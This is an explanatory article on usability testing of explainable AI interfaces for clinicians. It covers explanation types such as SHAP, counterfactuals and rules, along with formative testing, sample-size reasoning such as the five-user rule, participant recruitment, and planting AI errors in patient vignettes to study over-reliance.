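# Usability studies with clinicians for refining explainable AI interfaces in healthcare

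## What explanation interfaces are and why they are tested with clinicians

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician patient-specific predictions, warnings or recommendations. Many newer systems generate these with a machine-learning model, which learns patterns from past patients' records. Such a model is often too complex for anyone to trace how it produced a particular output. Developers therefore add an explanation interface, the part of the display that shows the user why the model gave its output or how much to rely on it. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for producing these explanations.

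In a usability study, researchers put such a display in front of doctors, nurses or other health professionals, give them tasks to do with it, and record where they fail, slow down or misunderstand. Developers have trouble finding these problems themselves because they already know what every bar and color means. Yet *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) cites a review of 512 XAI articles in which almost 60% reported no evaluation and only 8% reported a qualitative evaluation with domain experts. The paper also cites experiments in which explanations did not help people notice that the AI was wrong, so a team cannot assume that adding an explanation makes a system safer.

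### What the screen can show about one patient

In an invented example, a 71-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. Her breathing is fast, at 26 breaths a minute, and her oxygen saturation is low, at 91%. Her systolic blood pressure is 104 and her heart rate is 84. A model estimates her risk of needing intensive care within 24 hours at 32%. The average for patients on the ward is 8%, and the system raises an alert above 20%.

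A feature importance explanation scores how much each input contributed to the output. SHAP, a widely used method, starts from the average prediction and divides the difference between that and this patient's prediction among the inputs. Her chart might show breathing rate at +11 percentage points, oxygen saturation at +8, blood pressure at +4, age at +3 and heart rate at −2. Added to the average prediction of 8%, these contributions equal her prediction of 32% exactly (8 + 11 + 8 + 4 + 3 − 2 = 32).

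When inputs act together, the credit each one gets depends on the order in which they enter the calculation. The effects of blood pressure, age and heart rate simply add on in this model, so they can be left out here. Suppose the model would predict 8% without her breathing rate or oxygen saturation, 17% with only the breathing rate, 14% with only the oxygen saturation, and 27% with both. Breathing rate then adds 9 percentage points if it enters first (17 − 8) and 13 if it enters second (27 − 14). SHAP averages over the possible orders, which gives 11. For oxygen saturation, the values are 6 and 10, which average 8. The number of orders grows very fast with more inputs, so software often approximates the average.

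A counterfactual or what-if explanation shows how the prediction would change if some inputs were different. The software typically looks for the smallest change that would move the patient across a decision boundary. Here it might report that with a breathing rate of 18, the woman's predicted risk would be 17% and there would be no alert. Her actual risk may not fall with the predicted one. An opioid, for example, would slow her breathing and lower the score while possibly making her worse.

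Example-based explanations show past patients who are similar to the current one or who influenced the model's prediction. For example, an interface might show that four of the ten most similar patients went to intensive care. The value of such a comparison depends on how similarity is defined. According to Röber and colleagues' summary, Tonekaboni and colleagues concluded from their 2019 interviews with 10 clinicians that such examples were less helpful for this reason, and because patients who look alike can have very different outcomes.

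A rule might predict intensive care if the breathing rate is above 24 and oxygen saturation is below 92%. Sometimes the rule only approximates a more complex model. In other systems the rules are the model, as in the toy intensive-care case that Röber and colleagues showed to clinicians. Three of its four weighted rules applied to the patient. Two, with weights of 1.0 and 0.3, pointed to survival, and one, with a weight of 0.7, pointed to death, so the model predicted survival by 1.3 to 0.7.

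Finally, the screen can show how certain the risk estimate is, which is easy to confuse with the risk itself. A model might estimate a 32% risk from data on thousands of comparable patients or on a dozen. A display could show this difference with a range beside the estimate, perhaps 28% to 36% for thousands of patients and 10% to 60% for a dozen.

Röber and colleagues asked 11 clinicians in the Netherlands for their opinions of feature importance, counterfactuals and rules as explanations. The clinicians clearly preferred feature importance because they could read the bars at a glance. Some were suspicious of it because it was so simple, and one found it almost "not believable" for a complex decision. One objected that the counterfactual showed a different patient, and wondered why that patient had been chosen out of endless others. Rules gave a better sense of how the model decides, though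 two of ten doubted that anyone could use a long list of them on the spot. Interviewees also wanted to know how certain the model was. They gave these opinions in half-hour interviews about a made-up case with inputs called X1 to X5, without using a tool. Their preferences don't show that they understood the explanations, since people may well prefer a chart that they misread.

### One prediction or the whole model

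The woman's SHAP bars are a local explanation, which concerns one patient's prediction. A global explanation describes the model across all patients. A global chart for the same model might rank oxygen saturation first, age second and breathing rate third, even though her chart ranks breathing rate first and age fourth. The two charts are consistent, since age can strongly separate high-risk from low-risk patients across a ward and still add little to one 71-year-old's predicted risk. But a clinician who does not know which chart is local and which is global could reasonably conclude that the tool is inconsistent.

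In a model made of weighted rules, which Röber and colleagues call a glass-box model, the complete list of rules is a global explanation and the rules that apply to the woman are a local one. For an opaque or black-box model, developers usually compute explanations after the fact, one prediction at a time. These explanations leave out some of the information clinicians ask for. About half of the Dutch interviewees asked, unprompted, about the model's background, such as what data went into it, how large the sample was and how the developers validated it.

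### The method and the interface

The woman's bar chart depends on both a calculation and a design, and either can fail while the other works. A method such as SHAP computes the numbers. A designer then decides how many bars to show, what colors and labels to use, and whether clinicians must click to see the chart.

If a designer colors every input that raises the risk red, a nurse may read red as "abnormal result" and look for what is wrong with the patient's age, even though the numbers are right. This fault is in the interface, and watching a few nurses use it would probably expose it. If the chart is clear but the explanation method approximates the model badly, the nurse will understand the chart and come away with a false belief about the model. A usability session is unlikely to reveal this error, so it has to be checked computationally. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation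 of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should settle the mathematical properties of a method before they involve users.

People can also read a chart easily without understanding the model behind it. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues quote a study of a cervical cancer tool in which most of the experts found the visual elements easy to interpret and could identify the major and minor influences on a prediction, but still did not understand how the model worked.

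An explanation interface can be studied independently of the choice of algorithm, as a recent German project did with mockups and synthetic data. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's screens for a system that recommends ventilator settings in intensive care. Because this use is high-risk, European law requires an interface that allows human oversight. The first level showed the certainty of the recommendation and a warning when an input value was highly unusual. A second level, one step away, showed the available inputs, feature importance and rules. Four resident physicians found the second level useful, while four intensive-care nurses found it too detailed.

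Both groups saw the same mockups, so the quality of an explanation algorithm cannot account for the difference. Jung and colleagues favor profession as the explanation, which is plausible. But the physicians came from a research group involved in the project and had seen earlier explanation concepts, while the nurses were new to the project and needed a longer introduction. With eight participants, familiarity could account for some of the gap.

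### Formative and summative studies, and the design loop

Jung and colleagues describe their study as formative, meaning that they ran it during development to find problems and improve the design. A summative study tests a finished design against a stated requirement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, makes the same distinction. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), its guidance, describes formative evaluation as a way to identify an interface's strengths and weaknesses, along with potential use errors that could cause harm, at one or more stages of development. "Human factors validation testing" comes at the end and looks for use errors that could cause serious harm. FDA revised the guidance in August 2026. According to the consultancy Research Collective, the revision shortened the definition of formative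 evaluation, emphasized exploring strengths, weaknesses and unanticipated errors, and left the overall process largely unchanged.

A study's purpose determines what its results can show. In a formative study, the researcher can ask follow-up questions, try another design or fix the prototype between sessions, and one clinician's mistake may justify a change. A summative study needs a fixed design and a criterion chosen beforehand. If a handful of clinicians get through a formative session without trouble, the team has failed to find a problem, which is much weaker evidence than showing that the interface meets a requirement.

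Formative studies are part of a cycle in which a team builds a prototype, tests it, lists the problems, redesigns it, and tests it again. Suppose the first prototype shows the woman's five bars but leaves out the ward average. Three of five clinicians add up the bars, get 24, and ask why the screen shows 32. The team lists the problem, noting how many people it affected and what harm it could cause. The designer adds a first bar labeled "average patient on this ward: 8%". The researchers then test the new version with other clinicians, because the first five have already learned where the missing 8 points come from.

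The loop has its standard form in human-centred design, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out in ISO 9241-210, part of ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019). A predecessor, ISO 13407, dates from 1999, and ISO confirmed the current edition in 2025. The standard has four activities:

1. Understand and specify the context of use, meaning the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their environment.
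2. Specify the user requirements.
3. Produce design solutions, from rough sketches to working prototypes.
4. Evaluate the designs against the requirements.

The team alternates between the last two as it redesigns and tests, but a test can also send it further back. If clinicians explain that they would read the woman's score during the ward round and never at the bedside, the team has the context wrong, and better labels will not help. ISO recommends iterating because many needs emerge only during development, as users become better able to express them in response to a concrete proposal. The same standard defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context. The usability of a display therefore depends on who uses it, for what and where, so Jung's second level may be usable for a resident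 with ten minutes but not for a nurse at the ventilator.

The practice of observing users predates the standard. Psychologists were already collecting verbal protocols, records of what people say while they solve a problem, when Ericsson and Simon developed a theory of these reports in the early 1980s. Clayton Lewis at IBM introduced thinking aloud to interface design in 1982, and usability engineering developed around early testing and repeated redesign. In the 1990s, medical informatics researchers, including Andre Kushniruk and Vimla Patel, began recording clinicians as they worked with computerized patient records, and explainable AI researchers adopted these methods later.

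### How healthcare studies evaluate explanations

The review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues gives the broadest picture of what happens when researchers show AI explanations to users in healthcare. It covers 82 papers, all but two of them from 2019 or later. The reviewers searched five databases in May 2024 and found 8,226 papers after removing duplicates. They excluded 6,880 based on titles and abstracts, then 967 that had nothing to do with healthcare and 105 that were perspective pieces, the wrong type of publication or inaccessible. Of the remaining 274, they excluded 192, including 84 with no user study and 39 that did not evaluate the explanation. Smaller numbers of papers lacked study details or an AI component, or used participants without relevant knowledge.

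The reviewers also excluded 19 "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a person or a script stands in for the AI. They reasonably wanted explanations that reflect the limits of a real model, but early design work often has no trained model yet. A mockup study like the German ventilator project would not have qualified. The review therefore covers late prototypes better than early designs, a limitation the reviewers acknowledge.

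Feature importance was the most common type of explanation, used in 58 of the 82 studies, and SHAP was the most common method, used in 17. Twenty studies used what the reviewers call data-centric explanations, which put the input data in context, for instance by showing how it is distributed. Examples appeared in 14 studies, rules in 10 and counterfactuals in 8. Sixty-nine studies showed only local explanations, four showed only global ones, and nine showed both.

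To compare the evaluations, the reviewers ignored the names that each paper gave its measures and coded what the questions or metrics actually captured.

| What researchers measured | Meaning in the review | Studies (of 82) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Interprets the output, the explanation or the model correctly | 33 |
| Trust | Perceives the system as competent | 30 or 31 (the review gives both) |
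| Usefulness | Finds that the explanation helps to reach a goal | 27 |
| Information expectedness | Sees the reasons he or she anticipated | 25 |
| Performance | Does the task well, against a known correct answer | 23 |
| Confidence | Believes that his or her own decision is correct | 22 |
| Cognitive load | Mental effort the task requires | 20 |
| Satisfaction | Feels fulfilled when using the system | 11 |
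| Reliance | Willing to hand control to the machine | 2 |

Seventeen studies measured understanding only by asking participants whether they understood. The reviewers note that people tend to overestimate how well they understand things, and only two papers used a questionnaire to find out how participants thought the model worked. Performance is the only measure for which researchers consistently checked answers against the truth, and fewer than a third of the studies measured it. A clinician could report understanding, trust and confidence and still follow the AI when it is wrong.

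Results are also hard to compare across studies because most teams wrote their own questionnaires and almost none reused questions from earlier work. Babakov (2025) likewise sees no generally established practice for evaluating XAI techniques in medicine.

Of the 82 studies, 41 were purely quantitative, 31 mixed quantitative and qualitative methods, and 10 were purely qualitative. The mixed studies covered the most properties, almost seven on average, compared with about four for the quantitative ones. Interviews were by far the most common qualitative method, followed by open questions in questionnaires and thinking aloud. Of the 41 quantitative studies, 21 had 16 or fewer participants, which Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues consider too few for meaningful conclusions. They recommend a thorough qualitative study with a few clinicians instead when recruitment is difficult.

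## Choosing the participants and how many to see

Ward nurses, surgical residents and the intensive-care doctors they call for help might all use the risk display for the 71-year-old woman. Which of them a team should recruit, and how many, depends on what it wants to find out. To find where people have trouble with the display, a handful from each group may be enough for one round of testing. To learn whether nurses need a different display from doctors, the team has to see enough of both to tell a difference between professions from a difference between individuals. To estimate what share of nurses read the chart correctly, it needs far more than a handful. Even if only 55% of all nurses could read it, all five nurses in a sample of five would succeed about one time in twenty.

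### The chance that a small sample reveals a problem

Suppose the chart leaves out the ward average, which confuses some clinicians and not others. Let p be the chance that a session with one participant reveals this problem. The chance that the session misses it is 1 − p. If the sessions are independent, the chance that n of them all miss it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one session reveals it is therefore:

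1 − (1 − p)^n

If each participant has a probability p = 0.31 of revealing a problem, five participants have a 0.69^5, or 16%, chance of all missing it, and so an 84% chance of revealing it. With p = 0.10, five participants have only a 41% chance of revealing it. For n participants to have a 90% chance, (1 − p)^n must equal 0.10, so n = log(0.10) / log(1 − p). For p = 0.10 this gives 21.9, so the team needs 22 participants.

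| Chance that one session reveals the problem (p) | Chance with 5 participants | Chance with 15 participants | Participants needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 97% | over 99% | 4 |
| 0.31 | 84% | over 99% | 7 |
| 0.10 | 41% | 79% | 22 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 54% | 45 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 14% | 230 |

If every problem in an interface had the same p, the formula would also give the share of all problems that a team can expect to find. The popular claim that five users find 85% of usability problems comes from this assumption. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* says more carefully that five users reveal 85% of the problems that affect at least 31% of users, on the tasks in that particular test. Because nobody knows p for a problem that hasn't been found yet, in practice the formula helps a team decide how common a problem has to be before missing it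 is unacceptable.

### Why the assumptions fail for clinicians

Using one average p for a whole interface hides the difference between obvious and subtle problems. If an interface has ten problems, five with p = 0.57 and five with p = 0.05, the average is 0.31, and the formula predicts that five participants will find 84% of them. They would actually find almost all of the obvious problems but only 23% of the subtle ones, or 61% overall. Variation in p always lowers the yield below the formula's prediction, because later sessions mostly turn up the obvious problems again.

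The value of p also differs between people. Suppose that 60% of nurses take a red bar to mean an abnormal result, but only 2% of physicians do. With equal numbers of each, p again averages 0.31. Testing five nurses would have a 99% chance of revealing the misreading, compared with 10% for five physicians. Four physicians and one nurse would have a 63% chance, but nearly all of it comes from the nurse, and a team that sees one person out of five make a mistake may attribute it to that person rather than the interface.

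Participants also have to be independent of one another. Five residents who learned about the tool from the same consultant may share a misunderstanding. Group sessions violate independence more clearly. In the German ventilator project, Jung and colleagues had each group of four physicians discuss an explanation and then answer the comprehension questions collectively, so a correct answer is closer to one observation than to four.

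Finally, the calculation assumes that the researcher notices the problem whenever it occurs. Misread explanations are much harder to notice than a button someone cannot find, because a physician who misreads "+11 percentage points" may carry on calmly and finish the task. If 31% of participants misread the chart and the researcher catches half of them, p falls to 0.155, and the chance of finding the problem in five sessions drops from 84% to 57%. FDA discusses similar assumptions in its device guidance and concludes that none of them reflects the real world.

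The formula is least reassuring about errors that are rare and dangerous, such as trusting the woman's score when an opioid has lowered it while making her worse. Suppose one patient in 50 is in this position and 40% of clinicians would trust the lower score. A session with one randomly chosen patient then has a 0.8% chance of revealing the error, and the team would need 287 participants for a 90% chance of seeing it. For errors like this one, choosing the right case helps far more than recruiting more people. If the researcher shows this patient to everyone, p rises to 0.40 and five participants have a 92% chance of revealing the error.

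### The five-user rule

The figure of 0.31 comes from *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993), which fitted the curve to data from 11 earlier studies and averaged the values of p. Only five of the 11 were tests with users. In the other six, evaluators judged an interface against usability principles. The values of p ranged from 0.12 to 0.58, and the lowest came from an office suite with a spreadsheet, a word processor and other programs. Fifteen people revealed 145 problems in that suite, and 76 of those turned up with only one person. At p = 0.12, five users would find 47% of the problems. A risk display inside a full patient record may well be closer to the office suite than to the average.

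Nielsen and Landauer estimated costs and benefits for three example projects and, rather than settling on five, put the best number of test users at 7 for a small project, 15 for a medium-large one and 20 for a very large one. They calculated that in a medium-sized example the ratio of benefit to cost peaked at four evaluations, although up to 16 were still worth paying for. A team could choose four to get the most for its money, or 16 to find most of the usability problems.

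Nielsen popularized the rule in 2000, advising teams to test about five people at a time and redesign between rounds. This makes sense over several rounds, because the next five participants may find problems that the first five missed, and each round also tests the latest fixes. The advice does not justify stopping after one round.

Later tests of the rule gave mixed results. In *Reviewing and Extending the Five-User Assumption*, Borsci, Macredie and colleagues (2013) describe a 2001 experiment by Spool and Schroeder in which 49 people used four websites, and far more than five of them were needed to reveal 85% of the problems. They also mention a 2007 study by Lindgaard and Chattratichart that found only 35% of problems, rather than the 80% to 85% the rule predicts.

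Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 people and then drew random sets of them to see what a smaller study would have found. Sets of five found about 86% of the known problems on average, close to what the five-user rule predicts. But the best set found 99% and the worst only 55%, and a team that runs a single study can't tell which kind of set it has drawn. With 15 people, even the worst set found 90%. These percentages are shares of the problems that all 60 people revealed, so they leave out any problems that none of them revealed.

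The five-user rule spread anyway, especially among non-specialists. Borsci and colleagues examined 50 publications from 2001 to 2009 that cited the 1993 paper. Thirty-one adopted the five-user assumption, often while acknowledging its limits, and 19 criticized it. Of the 11 publications from other fields, including healthcare, nine adopted it.

### Guidance for medical devices

Regulators let manufacturers choose how many participants to include in formative tests, and the consultancy Emergo by UL (2021) noted that there was no specific regulatory guidance on the number. For the final validation test, FDA's 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, a figure taken from Faulkner's results. A display for both nurses and physicians would therefore need at least 30 participants.

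This is limited evidence for such an influential number. Faulkner tested one website, not a medical device, and Borsci and colleagues point out that other researchers cannot check her raw data. However, FDA calls 15 a practical minimum and accepts that some devices need more. It also describes validation testing as mainly qualitative, because the aim is to find out which part of an interface caused an error, not how often the error happens. A test with 15 participants would still miss a problem almost half the time if each participant had a 5% chance of revealing it (p = 0.05).

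The August 2026 revision does not seem to have changed any of this. None of the three changes Research Collective lists concerns sample size, and according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), FDA still expects representative users from each distinct population. A separate guidance from May 2026 sorts devices into three categories by how much usability evidence the manufacturer should submit. At FDA's July town hall, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), agency staff confirmed that the category does not affect how manufacturers should design their tests.

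### Deciding when to stop

A team can also use its own results to decide how many participants to see. Borsci, Macredie and colleagues (2014), in *How many testers are needed to assure the usability of medical devices?*, argue that no sample size chosen in advance can guarantee a reliable assessment. They propose that manufacturers track how many problems the sessions reveal and stop testing when the results justify it.

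Nielsen and Landauer give a simple way to estimate how many problems an interface contains and how many of them further sessions would reveal. If the interface contains N problems and each participant has a probability p of revealing any given one, a single participant reveals N × p problems on average, and a pair reveals N × p × (2 − p) different ones. Dividing the pair's average by the single participant's gives 2 − p. If six clinicians revealed an average of 8 problems each, and the average pair revealed 13.6 different problems, then 2 − p is 13.6 / 8 = 1.7, so p is 0.3 and N is 8 / 0.3, or about 27. The six sessions should have revealed about 24 of these, and a seventh would probably add one more.

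The estimate is rough. In the 1993 data, estimates of N based on four people had a standard deviation of 21%, which fell to 9% with six. They also tended to be too low, and subtle problems make this worse because the method uses a single average p. Counting the problems that only one participant revealed is a useful check. If they make up half the list, as they did with the office suite, there are probably many more to find.

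Neither method accounts for how much harm the remaining problems could do. *The Optimal Sample Size for Usability Testing, From the Manufacturer's Perspective* (2021) proposes a value-of-information analysis that includes the consequences of undetected use errors when setting the sample size. On this reasoning, a team should see more participants when a misreading could delay a transfer to intensive care than when it would only put a worklist in the wrong order.

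### Which groups to sample separately

The FDA treats two groups as distinct when their characteristics would probably affect how they use the device, or when they perform different tasks with it. This test also works well for formative studies. A ward nurse might use the woman's score to decide whether to call a doctor, while a resident might use it to decide whether to request an intensive-care bed. They need different information from the explanation and could make different mistakes, so the team should recruit enough of each to see a pattern.

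Seniority matters when the explanation could teach people something false. The physicians in the ventilator project wanted to drop the simplified rules, partly because inexperienced users might learn relationships from them that nobody had clinically validated. Only inexperienced users can show whether this happens, because an experienced consultant will probably notice an odd rule and discount it.

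A team must decide whether to recruit clinicians from more than one specialty. In *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023) tested an explanation of lung cancer relapse predictions with ten oncologists, the intended users. Ten oncologists reveal much more about how oncologists reason about such a tool than two clinicians from each of five specialties would. However, the results may not apply to a family doctor who sees the same prediction at a follow-up visit.

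The effects of profession and experience with AI are easy to confuse, which was a problem in the ventilator project. Of its four nurses, one reported no experience with AI-based decision support and three reported little, but the researchers did not ask the physicians. Jung and colleagues suggest that future studies stratify participants by AI literacy and experience with ventilation.

Full stratification quickly requires too many sessions. Three professions, two levels of seniority and two levels of AI experience make 12 groups, and five people in each would mean 60 sessions. A more realistic plan is to split the sample by the characteristic most likely to affect which errors people make, usually profession, and to vary the others within each group. A group of five nurses, for example, could include two who qualified recently and two who already work with a risk score. The team should record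 these details for every participant so that it can check, for instance, whether the nurses who misread a chart were the most recently qualified.

In mixed groups, a resident may not want to contradict a consultant who will later assess them, and a nurse may not want to admit confusion in front of doctors. Individual sessions avoid this. Jung and colleagues ran group sessions but kept physicians and nurses apart, partly to stop the physicians from influencing the nurses. But the physicians went first and objected so strongly to the rule-based explanation that the researchers never showed it to the nurses. Within each group, participants looked at every screen in silence before the discussion, which helps limit influence, but they filled in their individual ratings only after hearing everyone else's opinion.

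### Who agrees to take part

Clinicians who answer an invitation to try a new AI tool are probably more interested in AI than those who ignore the invitation. They may read charts more easily and forgive more faults, so problems that would stop a reluctant user appear less often in the sessions. A team can reduce this bias by describing the study as a test of a patient display, paying for people's time and holding sessions during working hours. It should also report how many people it asked and how many declined.

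Colleagues of the developers are the easiest participants to recruit, but they are often the least typical users. They may already know what the bars mean or be reluctant to criticize a friend's work. The FDA tells manufacturers not to use their own employees in validation tests, except in rare cases where all the users are employees. In the ventilator project, the researchers emailed five physicians in a research group involved in the project, and four accepted. One of these physicians found a contact among the nurses at the same hospital, who asked around informally. This is a reasonable way to get early feedback from busy people, but all eight participants came from one hospital, seven were men, and all were connected to the project or to someone who was.

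Staff in one department share local habits, such as the order in which they check vital signs or the threshold at which they call for help. A display that fits those habits can seem intuitive to them but confuse clinicians elsewhere. Similarly, the FDA generally wants validation participants to live in the United States because clinical practice, units of measurement and language differ between countries. In a formative study, including two or three participants from a second hospital is an easy way to check whether the display depends on local habits.

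Medical students can reveal interface problems, such as an unclear label or a second screen that is hard to find. But a student may not know that an opioid slows breathing, and so cannot show whether the woman's lower score would mislead a practicing doctor. Students are therefore good for a pilot session, and they are the right participants if trainees will use the tool. Otherwise, a paper should not report them as clinicians.

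Paying people to take part online without supervision carries a newer risk that they will use AI to answer or otherwise participate in bad faith. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, excluded five of their ten participants because their answers showed signs of this. The five they kept included a final-year medical student and several master's students. Live video sessions make such cheating much harder, and a team can also check participants' professional registration before booking them.

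### Language models as simulated participants

Researchers can also use AI participants on purpose. They prompt a language model to act as, for example, a surgical nurse with ten years of experience, give it screenshots or control of a browser, and collect its actions and comments. This can expose faults that would affect any user, such as a dead link, a label that changes between two screens, or a task nobody could complete. It costs little, so a team can do it before taking up any clinician's time.

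Sessions simulated with a language model are weak evidence about how clinicians understand an explanation. Language models learn from text that includes many descriptions of SHAP charts, so a model may well interpret a chart correctly where a nurse would not. A simulated session usually also leaves out interruptions, fatigue and responsibility for a real patient. A hundred simulated sessions do not count as n = 100 in the formula if they all run on the same model, because they are far from independent. Writing more personas will not reveal a problem that the model systematically misses.

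Before relying on simulated participants for more than rehearsing a study, a team should test one prototype with both clinicians and the simulation and compare the problems found. If clinicians reveal 20 problems and the simulation reveals 30, with 12 in common, the simulation has missed eight problems that clinicians had and produced 18 that they did not, some of which may still be genuine. Even a good match would apply only to that kind of display and those users, so a new explanation or a different profession would need its own comparison.

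## Building the prototype, the patient cases and the tasks

A usability session can only reveal problems that its prototype, patient cases and tasks can expose. A paper sketch of the 71-year-old woman's risk chart cannot show that the real one takes eight seconds to load. If the model is right about every patient in the session, researchers cannot find out whether a nurse would follow it when it is wrong. A nurse can also misread the chart without anyone noticing, unless at least one task requires reading it correctly.

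### How finished the prototype should be

A prototype can show predictions from a trained model or numbers that a designer made up, whether it is a rough drawing or a polished application.

| Prototype | What it can reveal | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Paper sketch | Missing information, unfamiliar terms, a wrong idea of when clinicians would look at it | Whether anyone can operate it |
| Static mock-up (a picture of the finished screen) | Misread labels, colors and charts | Navigation, and what happens when an input changes |
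| Clickable prototype (linked pictures) | Whether users find the second screen and get back | Anything off the prepared path |
| Human-simulated AI (a person produces the output) | How users react to a responsive system before a model exists | The model's own kinds of error |
| Working model | Implausible predictions and explanations, delays | How the tool fits into a real shift, unless the team tests it there |

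Early prototypes take little work to make, so a team can show several. In *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020) made five simple displays of SHAP explanations for a model that predicts deaths in pediatric intensive care. They showed them to 21 nurses and physicians in three focus groups. A "force plot", which lines up all the contributions along a single axis, confused some participants, so the final design used horizontal bars. Participants also wanted the baseline risk to be more prominent, because a 40% risk is more alarming when the baseline is 2%. They pointed out that a low consciousness score means little if the patient is sedated, and the display did not mention sedation.

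The displays did, however, use a real model's output, which tends to look less sensible than invented output. *Integrating Explainable Machine Learning in Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a static mock-up containing real explanations of chest X-ray predictions. The explanations came from LIME, a method that approximates a model's behavior around one prediction with a simpler model. The patches that supposedly raised the severity score did not look diseased, and showing a value for every patch confused people in testing. A designer drawing the mock-up by hand would probably have highlighted the diseased part of the lung, and the team would have tested an explanation that its software could not produce.

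Simulated output is still useful for questions about the display. Arun, Dahlem and colleagues (2025), in *From Insights to Interface*, showed five ophthalmologists a prototype for reading eye scans, with made-up AI suggestions and colored overlays. The doctors complained that suggestions repeated what was already in their notes. One asked, "What exactly is the blue box marking? Is it always accurate?" A legend would explain what the box marks, but the study could not test its accuracy because no model had produced it.

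In Wizard of Oz studies, a person plays the AI, and an AI's errors are hard to imitate. Jansen and Colombo (2022), in *Wizard of Errors*, asked ten design students with some machine-learning experience to act as an image-recognition system for a smart kitchen. For each ingredient, they chose either the correct label or one of several kinds of error. They mostly chose errors that made sense to a human, such as sugar for salt, and hardly ever an absurd one. They also gave correct answers higher confidence scores, whereas a real model can be just as confident when it is wrong. They labelled coconut oil wrongly 85% of the time, compared with 32% for the other ingredients, partly because some of them did not know what it looked like. This was a small experiment with students, but a doctor playing a risk model could easily produce only errors that a colleague might make. Scripting the output beforehand,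 using errors from a comparable real model, avoids improvisation.

A working model removes this problem, but a team's choice of patients can still hide the model's weak spots. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) built seven interfaces for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. All seven used one model that finds the 100 most similar past patients. Twenty-five physicians training in intensive care used the interfaces while thinking aloud. The researchers tested each interface only on the two patients for whom the model gave the most complete output. This improves the comparison of the designs, but in practice physicians would also see patients for whom the tool gives little information.

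### Choosing the patient cases

Sivaraman and colleagues chose four patient cases from about 15,000 real patient records. They began by narrowing the records down to patients whom the model rated as unusual and whose readings were abnormal in several organ systems. They then looked for scenarios that a critical care expert had described as classic difficult cases, such as borderline blood pressure in someone with heart failure who has just received a lot of fluid. Finally, they used the discharge notes to pick patients whose treatment involved an interesting decision.

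The team wanted hard cases because the clinicians they had observed on ward rounds mostly wanted help with those. Hard cases also give participants a reason to read the explanation. If a patient is obviously dying or obviously well, a physician can decide without looking at the chart, so the team learns nothing about the chart. Easy cases are useful for other reasons. When someone misreads the chart for a simple patient, the problem is probably the chart rather than the medicine. Easy cases also show whether an alert annoys clinicians by telling them what they already know. A sensible set covers the range, as in *Design and implementation of electronic health record integrated clinical prediction rules (iCPR)*, where ten primary care providers worked through written cases of patients at low, intermediate or high risk of strep throat or pneumonia.

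Real records are more convincing than invented ones, but they can reveal the answer. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* used real case records and removed the definitions of diagnostic labels that some of them contained. For the risk display, a nurse's note that reads "intensive care team informed", written an hour after the prediction, would reveal the answer in a similar way. The team should cut everything recorded after the point when the participant is supposed to decide.

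A vignette should keep the missing and outdated data found in real records, such as tests that nobody ordered and vital signs that are four hours old. Models can handle these gaps in ways that surprise clinicians. Barda and colleagues' model had a "missing" category for every input, so the absence of a test could itself change the prediction. Suppose the chart for one patient includes "lactate not measured: −2 points". A nurse may read this as a reassuring blood result, but it may only reflect that doctors order the test less often for patients who look well. A vignette with complete data would not reveal this misreading.

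### Including cases in which the model is wrong

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong. If the model is right in every case, a clinician who checks each prediction carefully and one who accepts it without reading will give the same answers.

A single patient's outcome cannot show that a risk score was wrong. If the model gives 100 patients a 32% risk and 68 of them never need intensive care, its predictions for that group were accurate. The error therefore has to come from information in the vignette that the model lacks or misinterprets. For example, the opioid lowers the score by slowing the patient's breathing, while cold fingers can make the sensor read a falsely low oxygen saturation, which makes the score too high. Before the sessions, a few senior clinicians who are not taking part should independently agree that each score is misleading, and in which direction.

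In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) planted errors in this way. They asked 38 intensive care physicians to prescribe fluids and a blood-pressure drug for six simulated patients with sepsis, before and after seeing advice presented as an AI's. The researchers had written all the advice and checked the scenarios with specialists who were not in the experiment. Each physician received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. The first was always safe, to establish trust, and the order of the rest varied. Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations but also 29% of the safe ones. Such studies need correct cases too, because a physician who rejected everything would catch every error.

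Festor and colleagues defined unsafe advice as an extreme overdose or underdose, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the share of unsafe advice that physicians stopped. A formative study should therefore include at least one subtler error. If a trained model exists, the best source is its own mistakes on patients it was not trained on, because each comes with the explanation the software would show. Inventing an error by changing only the prediction can spoil the test. If a designer lowers the woman's prediction from 32% to 12% but leaves her bars alone, the bars no longer add up to the prediction, and a participant may notice the arithmetic instead of the clinical problem.

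The proportion of AI errors also affects how clinicians behave. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, each participant saw 21 cases, 11 of them with deliberately incorrect recommendations, and learned after each one whether the AI had been right. This suits a study of how trust changes, but people soon learn to doubt a tool that is wrong more often than not. A model with 80% accuracy would be wrong about once in six cases. A small usability study may need two errors in six to observe how clinicians respond to them. Because this raises the error rate, the results can show whether clinicians are able to spot these errors, but not how often they would miss them at work. Participants should not know the number of errors in advance, and the team should tell them afterwards which predictions it had planted, as Festor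 and colleagues did.

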